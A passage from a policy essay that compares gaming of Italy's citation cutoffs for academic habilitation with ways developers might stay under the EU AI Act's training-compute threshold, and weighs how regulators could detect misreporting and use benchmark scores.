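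Erben and colleagues would also let providers leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. They argue that compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, so an error of this size hardly matters. This holds for a regulator choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, but not for a model at 1.1 × 10^25, which would fall to 0.94 × 10^25 if its provider left out 15%.

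Regulators have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed presuming that a company's update to its own model significantly changed the systemic risk, and so produced a distinct model, if the update used more than a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For companies that modify somebody else's model, the final guidelines use a third of the original model's compute. These tests can give opposite answers. If an update uses 10^25 FLOP and the original model used 6 × 10^25, the update is well over a third of the threshold but only a sixth of the original model's compute.

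For outside modifiers, the one-third threshold is only an indicator. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company close to the threshold can therefore argue about what its changes did, as well as how many operations they took.

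### How often an error changes the result

Suppose a model's true training compute is 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider's estimate has a log error of 0.3, meaning that the natural logarithm of the estimate varies around that of the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3. A typical estimate is then off by a factor of about 1.35 in either direction, which is close to the average gap between the two counting methods.

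If a model's true value is 0.8 × 10^25, the estimate exceeds 10^25 when it is more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times too high. The natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, or 0.74 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, an overestimate at least that large occurs about 23% of the time. So almost one in four providers with such a model would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties because of an error. The provider of a model truly at 1.25 × 10^25 has the same 23% chance of escaping those duties because the estimate falls below the threshold.

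The risk of misclassification falls quickly with distance from the threshold. A model truly at 0.5 × 10^25 is estimated to be above the threshold only 1% of the time, while one at 0.9 × 10^25 is estimated to be above it 36% of the time. A provider with complete logs should have an error well below 0.3, but the European notice may be due before training starts, when utilisation and the amount of training data are still forecasts. Outsiders who have to infer compute from benchmark scores have much larger errors.

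### Reducing wrong results

The simplest remedy is a margin. The Commission lets providers use any counting method if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30%. This allows for imperfect estimates but does not move the threshold. A regulator could go further and impose duties only when the estimate is above 1.3 × 10^25. The model at 0.8 × 10^25 would then be wrongly included only 5% of the time, but the one at 1.25 × 10^25 would be wrongly excluded 55% of the time. This margin is in effect a higher threshold. Whether a margin should sit above or below the threshold depends on which mistake is worse. For a ban, it should favour the developer, while a light reporting duty could start at estimates of 0.77 × 10^25, since adding 30% to that figure gives about 10^25.

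A required counting method addresses a different problem, which is that providers can now choose how to count. Two companies with identical training runs can report figures that differ by a factor of 1.4 and face different duties. Erben and colleagues would make providers report both estimates, so that they can't submit only the lower one, and use the geometric mean (the square root of the product). For estimates of 0.8 and 1.12 × 10^25, the mean is 0.95 × 10^25, so the model is below the threshold. However, a method can be wrong even when it is applied to everyone, as the agency's formula was in the case of the academic twins. It can also go out of date when developers adopt training techniques that it doesn't cover.

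A quick second look at close cases would reduce errors the most. Suppose a regulator accepts estimates below 0.7 × 10^25 or above 1.4 × 10^25 and asks for a recount of anything in between. The recount uses records of chips, hours and utilisation, has a log error of 0.1, and doesn't repeat the mistakes in the first estimate. The table shows the chance that the provider ends up with the duties under each rule.

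| True training compute | Plain threshold at 10^25 | Duties only above 1.3 × 10^25 | Recount between 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 23% | 5% | 4% |
| 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 77% | 45% | 97% |

The recount works better than the margin for both models because it adds information, while a margin only moves the line. Logs matter for the recount because comparing two rough estimates can't settle a case near the line. Gaps of up to twofold between the two estimates are normal, though Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. The edges of the recount range are also thresholds, but crossing one only triggers extra arithmetic.

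Restricting the second look to close cases also keeps the workload manageable. In the first habilitation round, the committee for applied medical technologies had two months to assess 1,164 applications and, by Marzolla's calculation, about 18,500 publications, too many to read carefully. A committee that only had to recheck the records of candidates within a few citations of a median could have corrected missing papers and wrong dates for most of those candidates.

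A recount can't settle cases where a model's true compute is almost exactly 10^25, because the result will fall on either side about half the time, however good the logs are. The regulator can only reduce the difference between the two sides, by phasing in the duties as compute rises. At present, a provider that crosses 10^25 takes on all the systemic-risk duties at once. A graded rule might require a notice at 0.5 × 10^25, an evaluation at 10^25 and an outside audit at 3 × 10^25, so that a small error would add one duty instead of all of them.

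Grading creates more lines, so more models will be close to one. It also works only for duties that a regulator can separate. A company can file a notice without running an evaluation, but half of a programme to protect a model from theft may do very little. The habilitation would have been similarly hard to grade, because a candidate either qualified or didn't.

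## Expecting gaming: what researchers and journals did

The Italian habilitation counted citations that candidates made to their own papers, so a candidate a few citations short of a median could reach it by citing their own work in their next article. Since 2018, researchers have measured self-citation by Italian academics. They agree that it rose after the reform, but disagree about how much it rose and how much of the increase was gaming.

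### Self-citation before and after the reform

*Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) compared whole countries to detect *citation clubs*, whose members agree to cite one another and so need not cite themselves unusually often. It measured *inwardness*, which is roughly the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with an author in the same country. If 300 of the 1,000 citations to Italian papers come from papers with an Italian author, Italy's inwardness is 30%.

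They calculated inwardness for the G10 (eleven countries, despite the name) for papers published from 2000 to 2016. Italy's rose from 20.6% to 30.7%. Until 2008 it moved much like the others, gaining 1.82 percentage points against an average of 1.18 for the other ten countries. From 2008 to 2016 it gained 8.29 points, while the other ten gained 3.55 on average. Germany had the next-largest gain, 5.47 points.

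This before-and-after comparison with a control group is better than looking at Italy alone because inwardness rose everywhere. Part of that rise is probably an artifact of the citation data, which end in 2018. Papers from 2016 had only about two years to collect citations, and authors tend to cite their own recent work before others do.

Italy also had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields, all except physics and astronomy, earth sciences, nursing and multidisciplinary journals. The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the new rules, but the rules could still have caused it because Baccini and colleagues assign each citation to the year of the cited paper. If someone cites their own 2010 paper in 2013 to reach a cutoff, the citation raises the figure for 2010.

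Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. Genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering had citation cutoffs, while applied economics, where the indicators covered only publications, served as the control. Self-citations rose in the three fields with citation cutoffs but did not rise significantly in applied economics. The increase was largest among assistant professors, associate professors and less-cited scientists, who had the most to gain.

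The largest effect was in managerial engineering, where self-citations among assistant professors rose by 179% between 2011 and 2014, as Seeber and colleagues report in a summary, *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*. This was an increase of 0.85 self-citations per article, from only about 0.5. Self-citations rose by 91% among associate professors and 43% among full professors in the field, and by 33% among assistant professors in genetics. Economics alone is a weak control, since economists may differ from geneticists in other ways, but a general change in Italian citation habits should have affected economists too.

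The largest study of individuals found a smaller effect. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) compared self-citation in 2008–2012 and 2013–2017 among 15,037 professors, all in fields with citation cutoffs. Self-citations per publication rose 15%, from 1.74 to 2.00. Some of this rise was expected because professors had more of their own papers to cite. After adjusting for this and for co-authors, specialisation, rank, gender and region, Abramo and colleagues estimated an increase of 9.5%, or about one extra self-citation for every six papers. When they let the effect vary by year, their model showed a clear jump in 2013, the first full year after the ministry published the criteria.

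The increase varied with what professors could still gain:

| Group after the first round | Reason to want more citations | Self-citation rate before 2013 (full professors = 1) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors who had not qualified | Strong | 0.88 | 15% |
| Full professors | Weak; committee members also had to clear cutoffs | 1.00 | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors who had qualified as associate | Could still seek to qualify as full professor | 1.13 | 4.2% |
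| Associate professors who had qualified as full | None from the habilitation | 1.10 | 3.3% |

Self-citation rates rose most in the group with the strongest incentive and least in the group with none, as the gaming explanation predicts. The groups in between fit less well. Full professors had little to gain, yet their rate rose more than twice as much as the rate for assistant professors who still had a promotion ahead. This may be because when a junior colleague cites a joint paper in another joint paper, the citation also counts as a self-citation for the senior author.

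The size of the effect depends on the control group. The unqualified group's rate rose about 11% more than that of associate professors with nothing left to gain, and about 5% more than that of full professors. The unqualified group also started with the lowest rate, so some of its increase may be a return towards the average.

All three studies used databases that had recorded citations for years before the rule existed, both for people it covered and for people it didn't. A regulator would need similar records to find out later whether a compute threshold changed what developers do. No public equivalent exists for compute, so the regulator would have to start collecting records before the duties begin.

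### How much of it was gaming

Self-citation can rise without gaming. Baccini and colleagues divide a country's self-citations into a normal part, which research would produce anyway, and a strategic part, and try to rule out growth in the normal part. International collaboration would raise inwardness, because their definition counts a French citation to a joint French-Italian paper as a self-citation for Italy. But Italian collaboration did not grow unusually fast, and Italy ended the period with the lowest level of collaboration among the European countries in the study.

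The other innocent explanation is specialisation. Researchers who move into narrower topics have fewer people to cite, so they cite themselves and their neighbours more. Baccini and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence against this, but they argue that for specialisation to explain the rise, researchers in almost every field would have had to narrow their work at the same time, only in Italy, and just as the evaluation rules changed. Abramo and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They measured specialisation by the number of subject categories in which each professor published, and the increase in self-citation remained after they adjusted for it. The rules may still have encouraged people to specialise.

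Abramo and colleagues raise an innocent explanation that the two-part division leaves out. Researchers who used to omit relevant papers of their own may have begun citing them once they knew that citations were being counted. The incentive would then have caused the rise, but each added citation would be legitimate. More than 41% of the professors did not increase their self-citation rate, and only 22 of 14,259 showed an extreme jump, so a few cheats cannot account for the national figures. These data can't separate careful crediting from mild padding, because both add a citation here and there.

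They also criticise inwardness as a measure because it can rise while self-citations fall, if citations from abroad fall faster, and because it covers private companies and fields in which the habilitation did not use citations. The inclusion of such fields is a problem for Baccini and colleagues, whose 23 fields include economics and the arts and humanities. Italy's national research assessment also used citation indicators, which might explain some of the spread, and the database covers Italian humanities poorly. But Seeber and colleagues found no significant rise in self-citation among applied economists, so the growth of inwardness in economics must have come from somewhere else.

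A rough calculation suggests that the national and individual studies measured partly different things. Suppose that Italy's inwardness in 2016 would have been 26.6% without the reform, 4.1 points lower than it was. Increasing the number of domestic citations by 9.5%, the increase that Abramo and colleagues found for self-citations, would add only about 1.8 points. Citation clubs could account for the other 2.3 points, but so could the broad definition of a national self-citation or some change that neither study measured.

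Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, found that national self-citation rates fell over time in most of the 50 countries they studied. They trace the anomalous trends in twelve countries, including Italy, Russia, Indonesia, Egypt and Colombia, to policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations. Finding a policy that explains an anomaly afterwards is weaker evidence than predicting the anomaly from the policy, and the result would mean little if many of the other 38 countries had similar incentives.

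Padding was probably real but modest for most people. The distinction between padding and careful crediting matters less for administering a cutoff than for judging individuals, because both inflate the count. Where the cutoff is the median among serving professors, inflation also raises the cutoff. If everyone adds 10%, the median rises by 10% and nobody gains. But not everyone inflated their count, so professors who hadn't changed their habits had to meet a cutoff that their colleagues had helped to raise.

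Abramo and colleagues argue that critics should also count the benefits of metrics before abandoning them. Two of them had earlier found that far fewer unproductive scholars advanced to professorships after Italy's reform. A rule that people game a little can still select better than the one it replaced, and Italy's old competitions selected poorly.

### How journals raise an impact factor

Journals have more ways to influence their number than researchers do, because editors control what they publish and what they ask of authors.

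A journal can raise its impact factor by requiring authors to cite it. Retraction Watch, a website that reports on problems in scientific publishing, describes a case from March 2026 in *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. The site's investigation found that the *International Journal of Surgery* required authors to cite reporting guidelines, and that this had inflated its impact factor. Suppose a journal publishes 200 articles a year, and the 400 from the past two years receive 1,200 citations, for an impact factor of 3.0. If every new article must cite two guidelines that the journal published last year, it gains 400 citations and its impact factor rises to 4.0. Such a requirement is hard to call misconduct when the guidelines are useful, and authors who want their paper accepted have little reason to object.

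Journals can also raise their impact factor by changing which items count. Because the denominator leaves out editorials, a journal benefits when Clarivate classifies a piece as an editorial instead of an article. Clarivate decides this for each section of a journal from features such as abstracts, length, references and data, and says that no single feature is decisive, which gives publishers room to dispute its decisions. It accepts corrections until 1 August each year, including the reclassification of items, but does not add citations that were missing from the original data. A publisher who wants a higher impact factor therefore has more to gain from disputing the denominator. For the journal with 4,806 citations and 1,015 articles and reviews, reclassifying 100 of those items as editorials would raise the impact factor from 4.7 to 5.3 with no new citations.

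In a citation ring, which Clarivate calls *citation stacking*, one journal cites another at an unusually high rate, mostly citing papers from the two years that count toward the impact factor. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists two such pairs. In one, the donor journal supplied 31% of the citations behind the recipient's impact factor, and 83% of the donor's citations to the recipient were to papers from those two years. Scholars who were simply using the recipient's work would probably have cited more of its older papers.

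### What Clarivate does about it

When a journal's citations are distorted, Clarivate withholds, or *suppresses*, its impact factor for one year. It tells the publisher beforehand, considers appeals that rest on data, and keeps the journal in its database. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2024) that the company does not presume a motive. This makes the sanction easier to apply, since Clarivate only has to show that the figure is misleading, not that an editor meant to mislead.

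Clarivate judges self-citation by ranking the journals in each field with and without their self-citations and checking how far each one moves. It does not rely on the percentage of self-citations alone. Among the journals suppressed in 2025, self-citations made up 67% of the relevant citations at one biochemistry journal and shifted its rank by 17%. At a mechanical engineering journal, they made up 64% and shifted its rank by 43%.

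Clarivate's guide lists the data it examines but gives no cutoffs. This makes it harder for editors to stay just below a cutoff, although they can learn something from the published cases. No journal on the 2025 list had a self-citation share below 49%, so an editor who keeps the share at 40% can reasonably hope to stay off the list.

The number of journals suppressed each year has ranged from three to 33. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog on academic publishing, counted 20 in 2018, six of them for stacking. According to Retraction Watch, there were 33 in 2020, ten in 2021 and three in 2022. Retraction Watch (2025) reports four in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, of which four were for stacking. *南迪塔·夸德里：科研评价改革，需警惕不正当激励* (张, 2026), an interview with Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Clarivate's Web of Science, gives eight for 2026.

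These counts can't show whether manipulation is growing, because Clarivate's method and coverage changed. In 2020 it began comparing journals within fields and stopped looking only for extreme outliers. In 2024 it added about 7,200 journals, which it says contributed to that year's increase. Eight suppressions among 22,643 journals, or about one in 2,800, could mean that manipulation is rare or that Clarivate catches only the crudest cases.

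Clarivate can also stop indexing a journal's new articles while it reviews the journal's quality. It did this to a group of surgery journals a week after the Retraction Watch investigation. Quaderi says that Clarivate opens these reviews only after many warning signs, and that it removes 85% of the journals it reviews from the database. A removal rate that high suggests few false alarms, but also that many weaker cases never get a review. To protect the other 15%, Clarivate publishes only the names of journals it has removed.

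### How detection misfires

Any test for unusual citing needs a definition of self-citation, and the definition can affect whose citing looks unusual. Suppose Anna and Ben write a paper together, and Ben later cites it in a paper that Anna did not work on. A narrow definition treats this as a self-citation for Ben only, while a broad one, which counts any citation between two papers that share an author, treats it as a self-citation for Anna too.

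Abramo and colleagues describe a researcher from a published ranking of 100,000 highly cited scientists. Under the broad definition, 92% of the researcher's citations in one year were self-citations, among the highest rates in the ranking. Checking by hand with the narrow definition, Abramo and colleagues found a figure below 25%. Nearly all of the researcher's papers had a much more prolific co-author, who often cited the joint work. The researchers who compiled the ranking had warned against using a cutoff to separate honest scientists from dishonest ones. In this case, a 50% cutoff under the broad definition would have led to a false accusation.

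The narrow definition has the opposite weakness, because it misses citation clubs altogether. From outside, a club looks much like colleagues who work on the same problem and read one another's papers. The broad definition therefore suits spotting shifts across a whole country or field, while anyone judging a person needs the narrow one and should still read some of the papers. The two definitions often give very different self-citation rates. Abramo and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian scientists in which the rate was 21% under the broad definition and 11% under the narrow one.

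Small fields cause similar trouble for tests of journals. In October 2018, Phil Davis argued on The Scholarly Kitchen that Clarivate's suppression of three economic history journals reflected its methods more than any manipulation. If three journals publish most of the work in a specialty, each will naturally receive a large share of its citations from the other two. Comparing journals within their own subject category, as Clarivate has done for self-citation since 2020, should help, but a small specialty inside a large category can still look abnormal.

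### Excluding, capping or discounting self-citations

Seeber and colleagues recommend leaving self-citations out of the count. They would also give less weight to repeated citations from the same author, which would make citation clubs less useful. Abramo and colleagues object that excluding self-citations punishes honest researchers, particularly productive ones in narrow specialties. They estimate that exclusion would remove about ten ordinary self-citations for every one that might be illegitimate. They would rather have editors and reviewers remove the unjustified ones. But editors have a reason not to, because their journal's impact factor rises when an author cites an earlier paper in the same journal.

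Times Higher Education's *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) announced a cap in September for the 2028 edition of its world university rankings, to protect them from manipulation. Universities have plenty of reason to manipulate rankings because the rewards of a high rank include better recruitment, investment and, in many countries, more public funding, according to Baty's *Protecting the integrity of university rankings* (2025).

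Suppose a ranking lets self-citations make up at most a quarter of the citations it counts. A university with 6,000 outside citations and 4,000 self-citations would have only 2,000 of its self-citations counted, for a total of 8,000. One with 6,000 outside citations and 1,000 self-citations would lose nothing, and could add another 1,000 self-citations before the cap had any effect. A cap therefore limits the worst cases but still lets universities below it increase their self-citations, so it works best when it is close to the ordinary rate for the field.

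### Several indicators

The Leiden Manifesto advises evaluators to use several indicators, because relying on one invites gaming. Italy used three, but researchers still cited strategically, so Baccini and colleagues conclude that the advice failed.

Italy was a poor test of the advice, though, because two of its three indicators, total citations and the h-index, were calculated from the same citations. Suppose a researcher has ten papers with 12, 10, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 3 and 1 citations. The total is 68 and the h-index is 6. To qualify, the researcher needs more than 70 citations and an h-index above 6. If the researcher publishes one new article that cites three of these papers, including the one with 6 citations, the total rises to 71 and the h-index to 7, so both exceed their cutoffs. The article also adds one to the third indicator, the number of papers.

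Using several indicators makes gaming harder only if candidates have to do something different to raise each one. The requirement to beat two out of three weakened this protection further, since candidates could choose the two that were easiest to raise. Times Higher Education's rankings are another example. According to IREG Observatory's *THE World University Rankings Introduce New Methodology*, an earlier overhaul cut the weight of the existing citation measure from 30% to 15% and added three other citation-based measures of research. The rankings still needed a cap on self-citations afterwards.

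The results for applied economists in the study by Seeber and colleagues suggest that the choice of indicators matters more than their number. These economists also faced several indicators, but none counted citations, and their self-citations did not rise significantly. Their system could still be gamed, because indicators based on books and approved journals reward people for splitting their work into more publications or steering it towards those journals, and a study of self-citation would not detect either.

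## Expecting gaming: how developers can respond to a compute threshold

A researcher gives up almost nothing by citing their own work, but an AI developer who wants a lower compute total normally has to train with fewer operations and gets a weaker model. How much gaming a regulator should expect depends largely on this difference.

### What it costs to stay below the line

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because training with less compute produces a weaker model. If a company does this to avoid the duties, its model at least needs them less.

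The argument is stronger for some developers than for others. Suppose one company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and another plans one of 10^26. To stay at the European threshold of 10^25, the smaller company would have to cut a sixth of its operations and the larger one nine-tenths. One way to measure these cuts is by how long better algorithms would take to make up for them. At the annual efficiency gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold that Epoch AI reports, the smaller company would recover the lost ability in six weeks to four months, and the larger one in 1.4 to 3.9 years.

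The cut would also save the smaller company about $1.4 million, at 2024 prices of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. Avoiding the threshold therefore requires a large sacrifice from the leading laboratories, but it may be almost as easy as adding a self-citation for a company whose plans already put it close to the threshold.

### Efficiency, reuse and what counts as training

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a compute threshold gives companies one more reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because compute costs money. By contrast, American law regulates banks differently depending on how much capital they hold, which gives them a reason to stay small even though companies generally want to grow.

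This is a good point about incentives, but it leaves out what developers gain from using more compute. Erben and colleagues report that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of cutting their bills, so the pressure to economise has not reduced the total compute used at the frontier. That pressure probably matters more for companies with fixed budgets. Hyperdimensional gives the example of a model from Cohere, a company that makes language models for businesses. The model outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters. Parameter count is not a measure of compute, but a much smaller model usually takes fewer operations per token to train.

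Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains erode a threshold, but they regard this as ordinary progress rather than circumvention. That seems right about the developers' conduct, though it doesn't help a regulator whose fixed threshold covers fewer of the capable models each year.

Developers can also build on existing models. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four broad ways to get frontier abilities while keeping training compute below a threshold. Three of them start from existing models, and the fourth is to use more compute when running the model.

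Erben and colleagues think the worst case for regulators is that companies stop training large new models and keep improving old ones with little additional compute. A compute threshold would then give no early warning. The researchers saw no sign of this in 2025, though reasoning training, which starts from an existing model, was already growing faster than pre-training. The Commission has partly addressed the problem by telling providers to count the compute used to produce any existing parameters they build into a model.

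The definition of training matters too. Erben and colleagues warn that each official definition creates an incentive to design models that comply technically but defeat the purpose of the count. The parallel with publishers who want articles reclassified as editorials is an inference. An important difference is that Clarivate classifies journal articles, whereas an AI provider classifies its own operations and a regulator may never check the result.

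Changes to a definition make this kind of avoidance risky. Erben and colleagues imagine a provider that uses a new training technique outside the current definition and plans its release assuming it has no systemic-risk duties. If the regulator updates the definition while the model is still in training, the plan fails. But an honest provider whose technique happened to fall outside the definition would also face duties it had not planned for.

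A strict count can also discourage useful techniques. Suppose a laboratory merges two independently trained models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the rule adds their compute, the merged model totals 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. The laboratory could avoid the duties by not merging the models, but it would give up a modest improvement. Erben and colleagues note that merging parallel branches of training is already standard practice at some companies, and they ask regulators for specific guidance on such cases.

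### Three companies with the same number

Suppose three companies each train a model about as capable as one that normally takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and each records 0.9 × 10^25 in its documentation. Company A used 1.2 × 10^25 and lied. Company B planned to use 1.2 × 10^25, then redesigned its training to avoid the systemic-risk duties. Company C found a more efficient way to train and never thought about the threshold.

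Only Company A cheated, because only its figure is false. Company B followed the law as written but gamed the measure, lowering the number while keeping the ability it stands for. Company C simply saved money. In all three cases a capable model goes unexamined, which weakens a trigger meant to bring such models to a regulator's attention. A company that stayed below the threshold by training a weaker model would do less damage, which is the case Heim and Koessler's argument covers.

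The remedies also differ. Penalties can deter Company A. For Company B, a regulator can change what counts as training or, in Europe, designate the model individually. Company C's model is a reason to lower the threshold, though how far is uncertain.

Outsiders can't tell B from C, just as they can't tell careful crediting from mild padding in Italian citation data. Only internal plans and messages would show the difference. A rule that punished companies for *intending* to stay below the threshold would be hard to enforce and could make them nervous about ordinary efficiency work.

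Transformer argues that secret training is very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This is persuasive for the largest runs but less so near 10^25 FLOP, because falling prices would cut the cost of such a run to between $3 million and $4 million by the end of 2026. The argument also applies only to companies like A, because B has nothing to hide.

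### Whether training runs cluster below the thresholds

If developers were holding their training runs below a compute threshold, there would be unusually many models just under it and unusually few just above it. The public data cannot show whether this is happening.

Epoch AI's list is the most detailed public one for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it starts at the threshold and leaves out the uncertain cases below it. A few models are known to be close. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Meta's video generator Movie Gen took slightly less than 10^25. Neither figure is evidence of motive. Meta also trained Llama 3 models with 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently to offer small, medium and large versions of a product.

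Six models on the list are estimated to be just above the threshold, and developers who were trying to stay below it would have stopped training a little earlier. But the list ends in mid-2025, before the European duties applied, so it can't show how developers behave now that they do.

Near the 10^26 threshold, the list has no estimates between 6.4 × 10^25 (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4). This gap isn't evidence of clustering either, because the list has too few models of this size to show a pattern and the state laws that use this threshold came later.

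The errors are also much larger than the pattern a researcher would be looking for. Epoch AI labels a record "confident" if it is accurate within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten, and "speculative" within a factor of 30. The true value for a "confident" record of 0.9 × 10^25 could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.7 × 10^25.

Suppose 20 developers had deliberately stopped at 0.9 × 10^25, and outsiders estimated their compute from benchmark scores with an average error of a factor of 2.2, the figure from Epoch AI's own test. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, only about two of the 20 estimates would fall between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^25. About nine would be above the 10^25 threshold, so the estimates would not reveal that all 20 developers had avoided it.

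Another approach is to compare the number of models above a threshold with the number expected without regulation. Epoch AI's projections could serve as the baseline, because they do not account for regulation. But its scenarios range from about 10 to about 80 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, so the comparison would not reveal whether a few developers had held back.

The information is also getting worse. In its summary of findings, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, but the largest known run it lists is still xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

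The European Commission is better placed to run the test. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document training compute, training time and energy use, even for models below 10^25, and must provide this information on request. The record is incomplete because free and open-source models are exempt, and their developers have an extra reason to stay below the threshold.

### Checking what companies report

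The Commission gained the powers it needs for such checks on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

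One of the three checks Erben and colleagues recommend is to make providers report compute by both counting methods, which also helps to expose omissions. An estimate based on chip time typically includes everything the chips did, so it gives an upper limit on the total. If a provider leaves a stage of training out of its architecture-based figure, the gap between the two figures will widen.

However, both figures come from the provider, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them would not detect deliberate fraud.

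A regulator could also check reported compute against energy use. Suppose a provider reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips, which do about 10^15 operations per second at full speed and draw up to 700 watts. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 6.25 million chip-hours and at most about 4.4 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. But utilisation in language-model training ranges from about 20% to 60%, so an accurate report could correspond to anywhere from 2.9 to 8.8 gigawatt-hours, before adding cooling and other equipment. The regulator could therefore use energy records to detect a tenfold understatement, but not a company that reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP when it used 1.2 × 10^25.

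Another check is to flag models that are unusually strong for their reported compute. A regulator would infer compute from benchmark results and investigate when the inferred figure is far above the declared one. Suppose the regulator investigates whenever the inferred figure is at least three times the reported one, and the errors are the same as in the clustering example:

| What the provider did | Chance of a flag |
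|---|---|
| Reported the true figure | 13% |
| Reported 0.9 × 10^25 after using 1.2 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Reported a tenth of the true figure | 89% |

Flagging would therefore catch gross lies but miss most small ones, and regulators would end up questioning some honest companies. When Epoch AI tested its method on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model had used only 1.0 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have suspected an efficient developer of hiding almost four-fifths of its compute. Epoch AI also declined to apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, because their scores may relate to compute differently, so a regulator would have to recalibrate it for those models.

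Even so, this is the only one of the three checks that could bring all three companies in the example to a regulator's attention. A surprisingly strong model is worth examining whether its developer lied, redesigned the training or found a more efficient training method. The check works well as a trigger as long as regulators respond to a flag with questions and don't treat it as proof of misconduct.

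Regulators would need information from other sources to find training runs that a company never declared. Erben and colleagues discuss asking cloud companies, which already collect data on their customers' workloads for billing. These records would give an upper limit on a customer's training compute, but they are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. Most data centres are also outside Europe. Regulators could also map large computing clusters from public reports, or from satellite images and energy data as a last resort. Chips that log their own workloads could in theory help much more, but the technology did not exist when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025.

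Finally, they recommend protecting whistleblowers, including employees of cloud companies. The AI Act already applies the EU's general directive on whistleblowers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report (高, 2026), describes a secure and confidential channel that the Commission has opened for people who work with AI providers. Someone inside a company may know that a reported total is false even when every outside estimate is too rough to tell. But an engineer who helped Company B redesign its training has nothing illegal to report.

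## Using benchmark scores as pass marks

A benchmark could have shown that the three companies in the last example had equally capable models, whatever their recorded compute totals. Scores appeal to regulators mainly because they depend on what a model does, not on how its developer trained it. But developers can change a score more easily than a compute total, and a score often means less than it seems to.

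### Where scores already act as lines

Some large developers write their own thresholds by specifying in advance which abilities would create intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association. The report's example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

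In the frameworks they published in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all defined dangerous abilities in words rather than by benchmark scores, and each company decided for itself which scores would count as a warning. OpenAI separated "High" capability, which required safeguards before release, from "Critical" capability, which also required them during development. Google DeepMind set an "alert threshold" on its early-warning tests so that it would be warned before a model reached the dangerous level.

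The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by using benchmark scores to put an upper bound on its risk. A model that fails textbook questions about viruses probably can't guide a novice through making one, so a low score is fairly good evidence of safety. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because practical help takes more than textbook knowledge. Once models do well on every available test, the tests no longer provide an upper bound, and the developer needs a different argument for release.

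A company can instead simulate the threat. The Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices attempt the core steps of a simulated biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. This comes closer to measuring whether the model would help an attacker, but small trials give imprecise estimates. If 6 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 30 with it, the estimated gain is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +43. The company would not know whether its model had made no difference or had tripled the success rate.

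Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes in a request for proposals that *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises to act if a model reaches some capability, rely on accurate evaluations. It describes capability evaluations as "not on track" for that role.

European law also uses benchmarks without setting a score. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria that the Commission weighs when deciding whether to designate a model as carrying systemic risk. One covers benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including how many tasks it handles without extra training, how readily it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

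The Joint Research Centre commissioned two studies on these questions for the collection that includes the study by Erben and colleagues. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and the other examines the role of safety benchmarks. The collection's editors say that many of the problems still have no widely accepted solution. A pass mark should be a maximum score on a capability benchmark, which measures what a model can do, and a minimum score on a safety benchmark, which measures how a model behaves.

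### Averages, error bars and prestige

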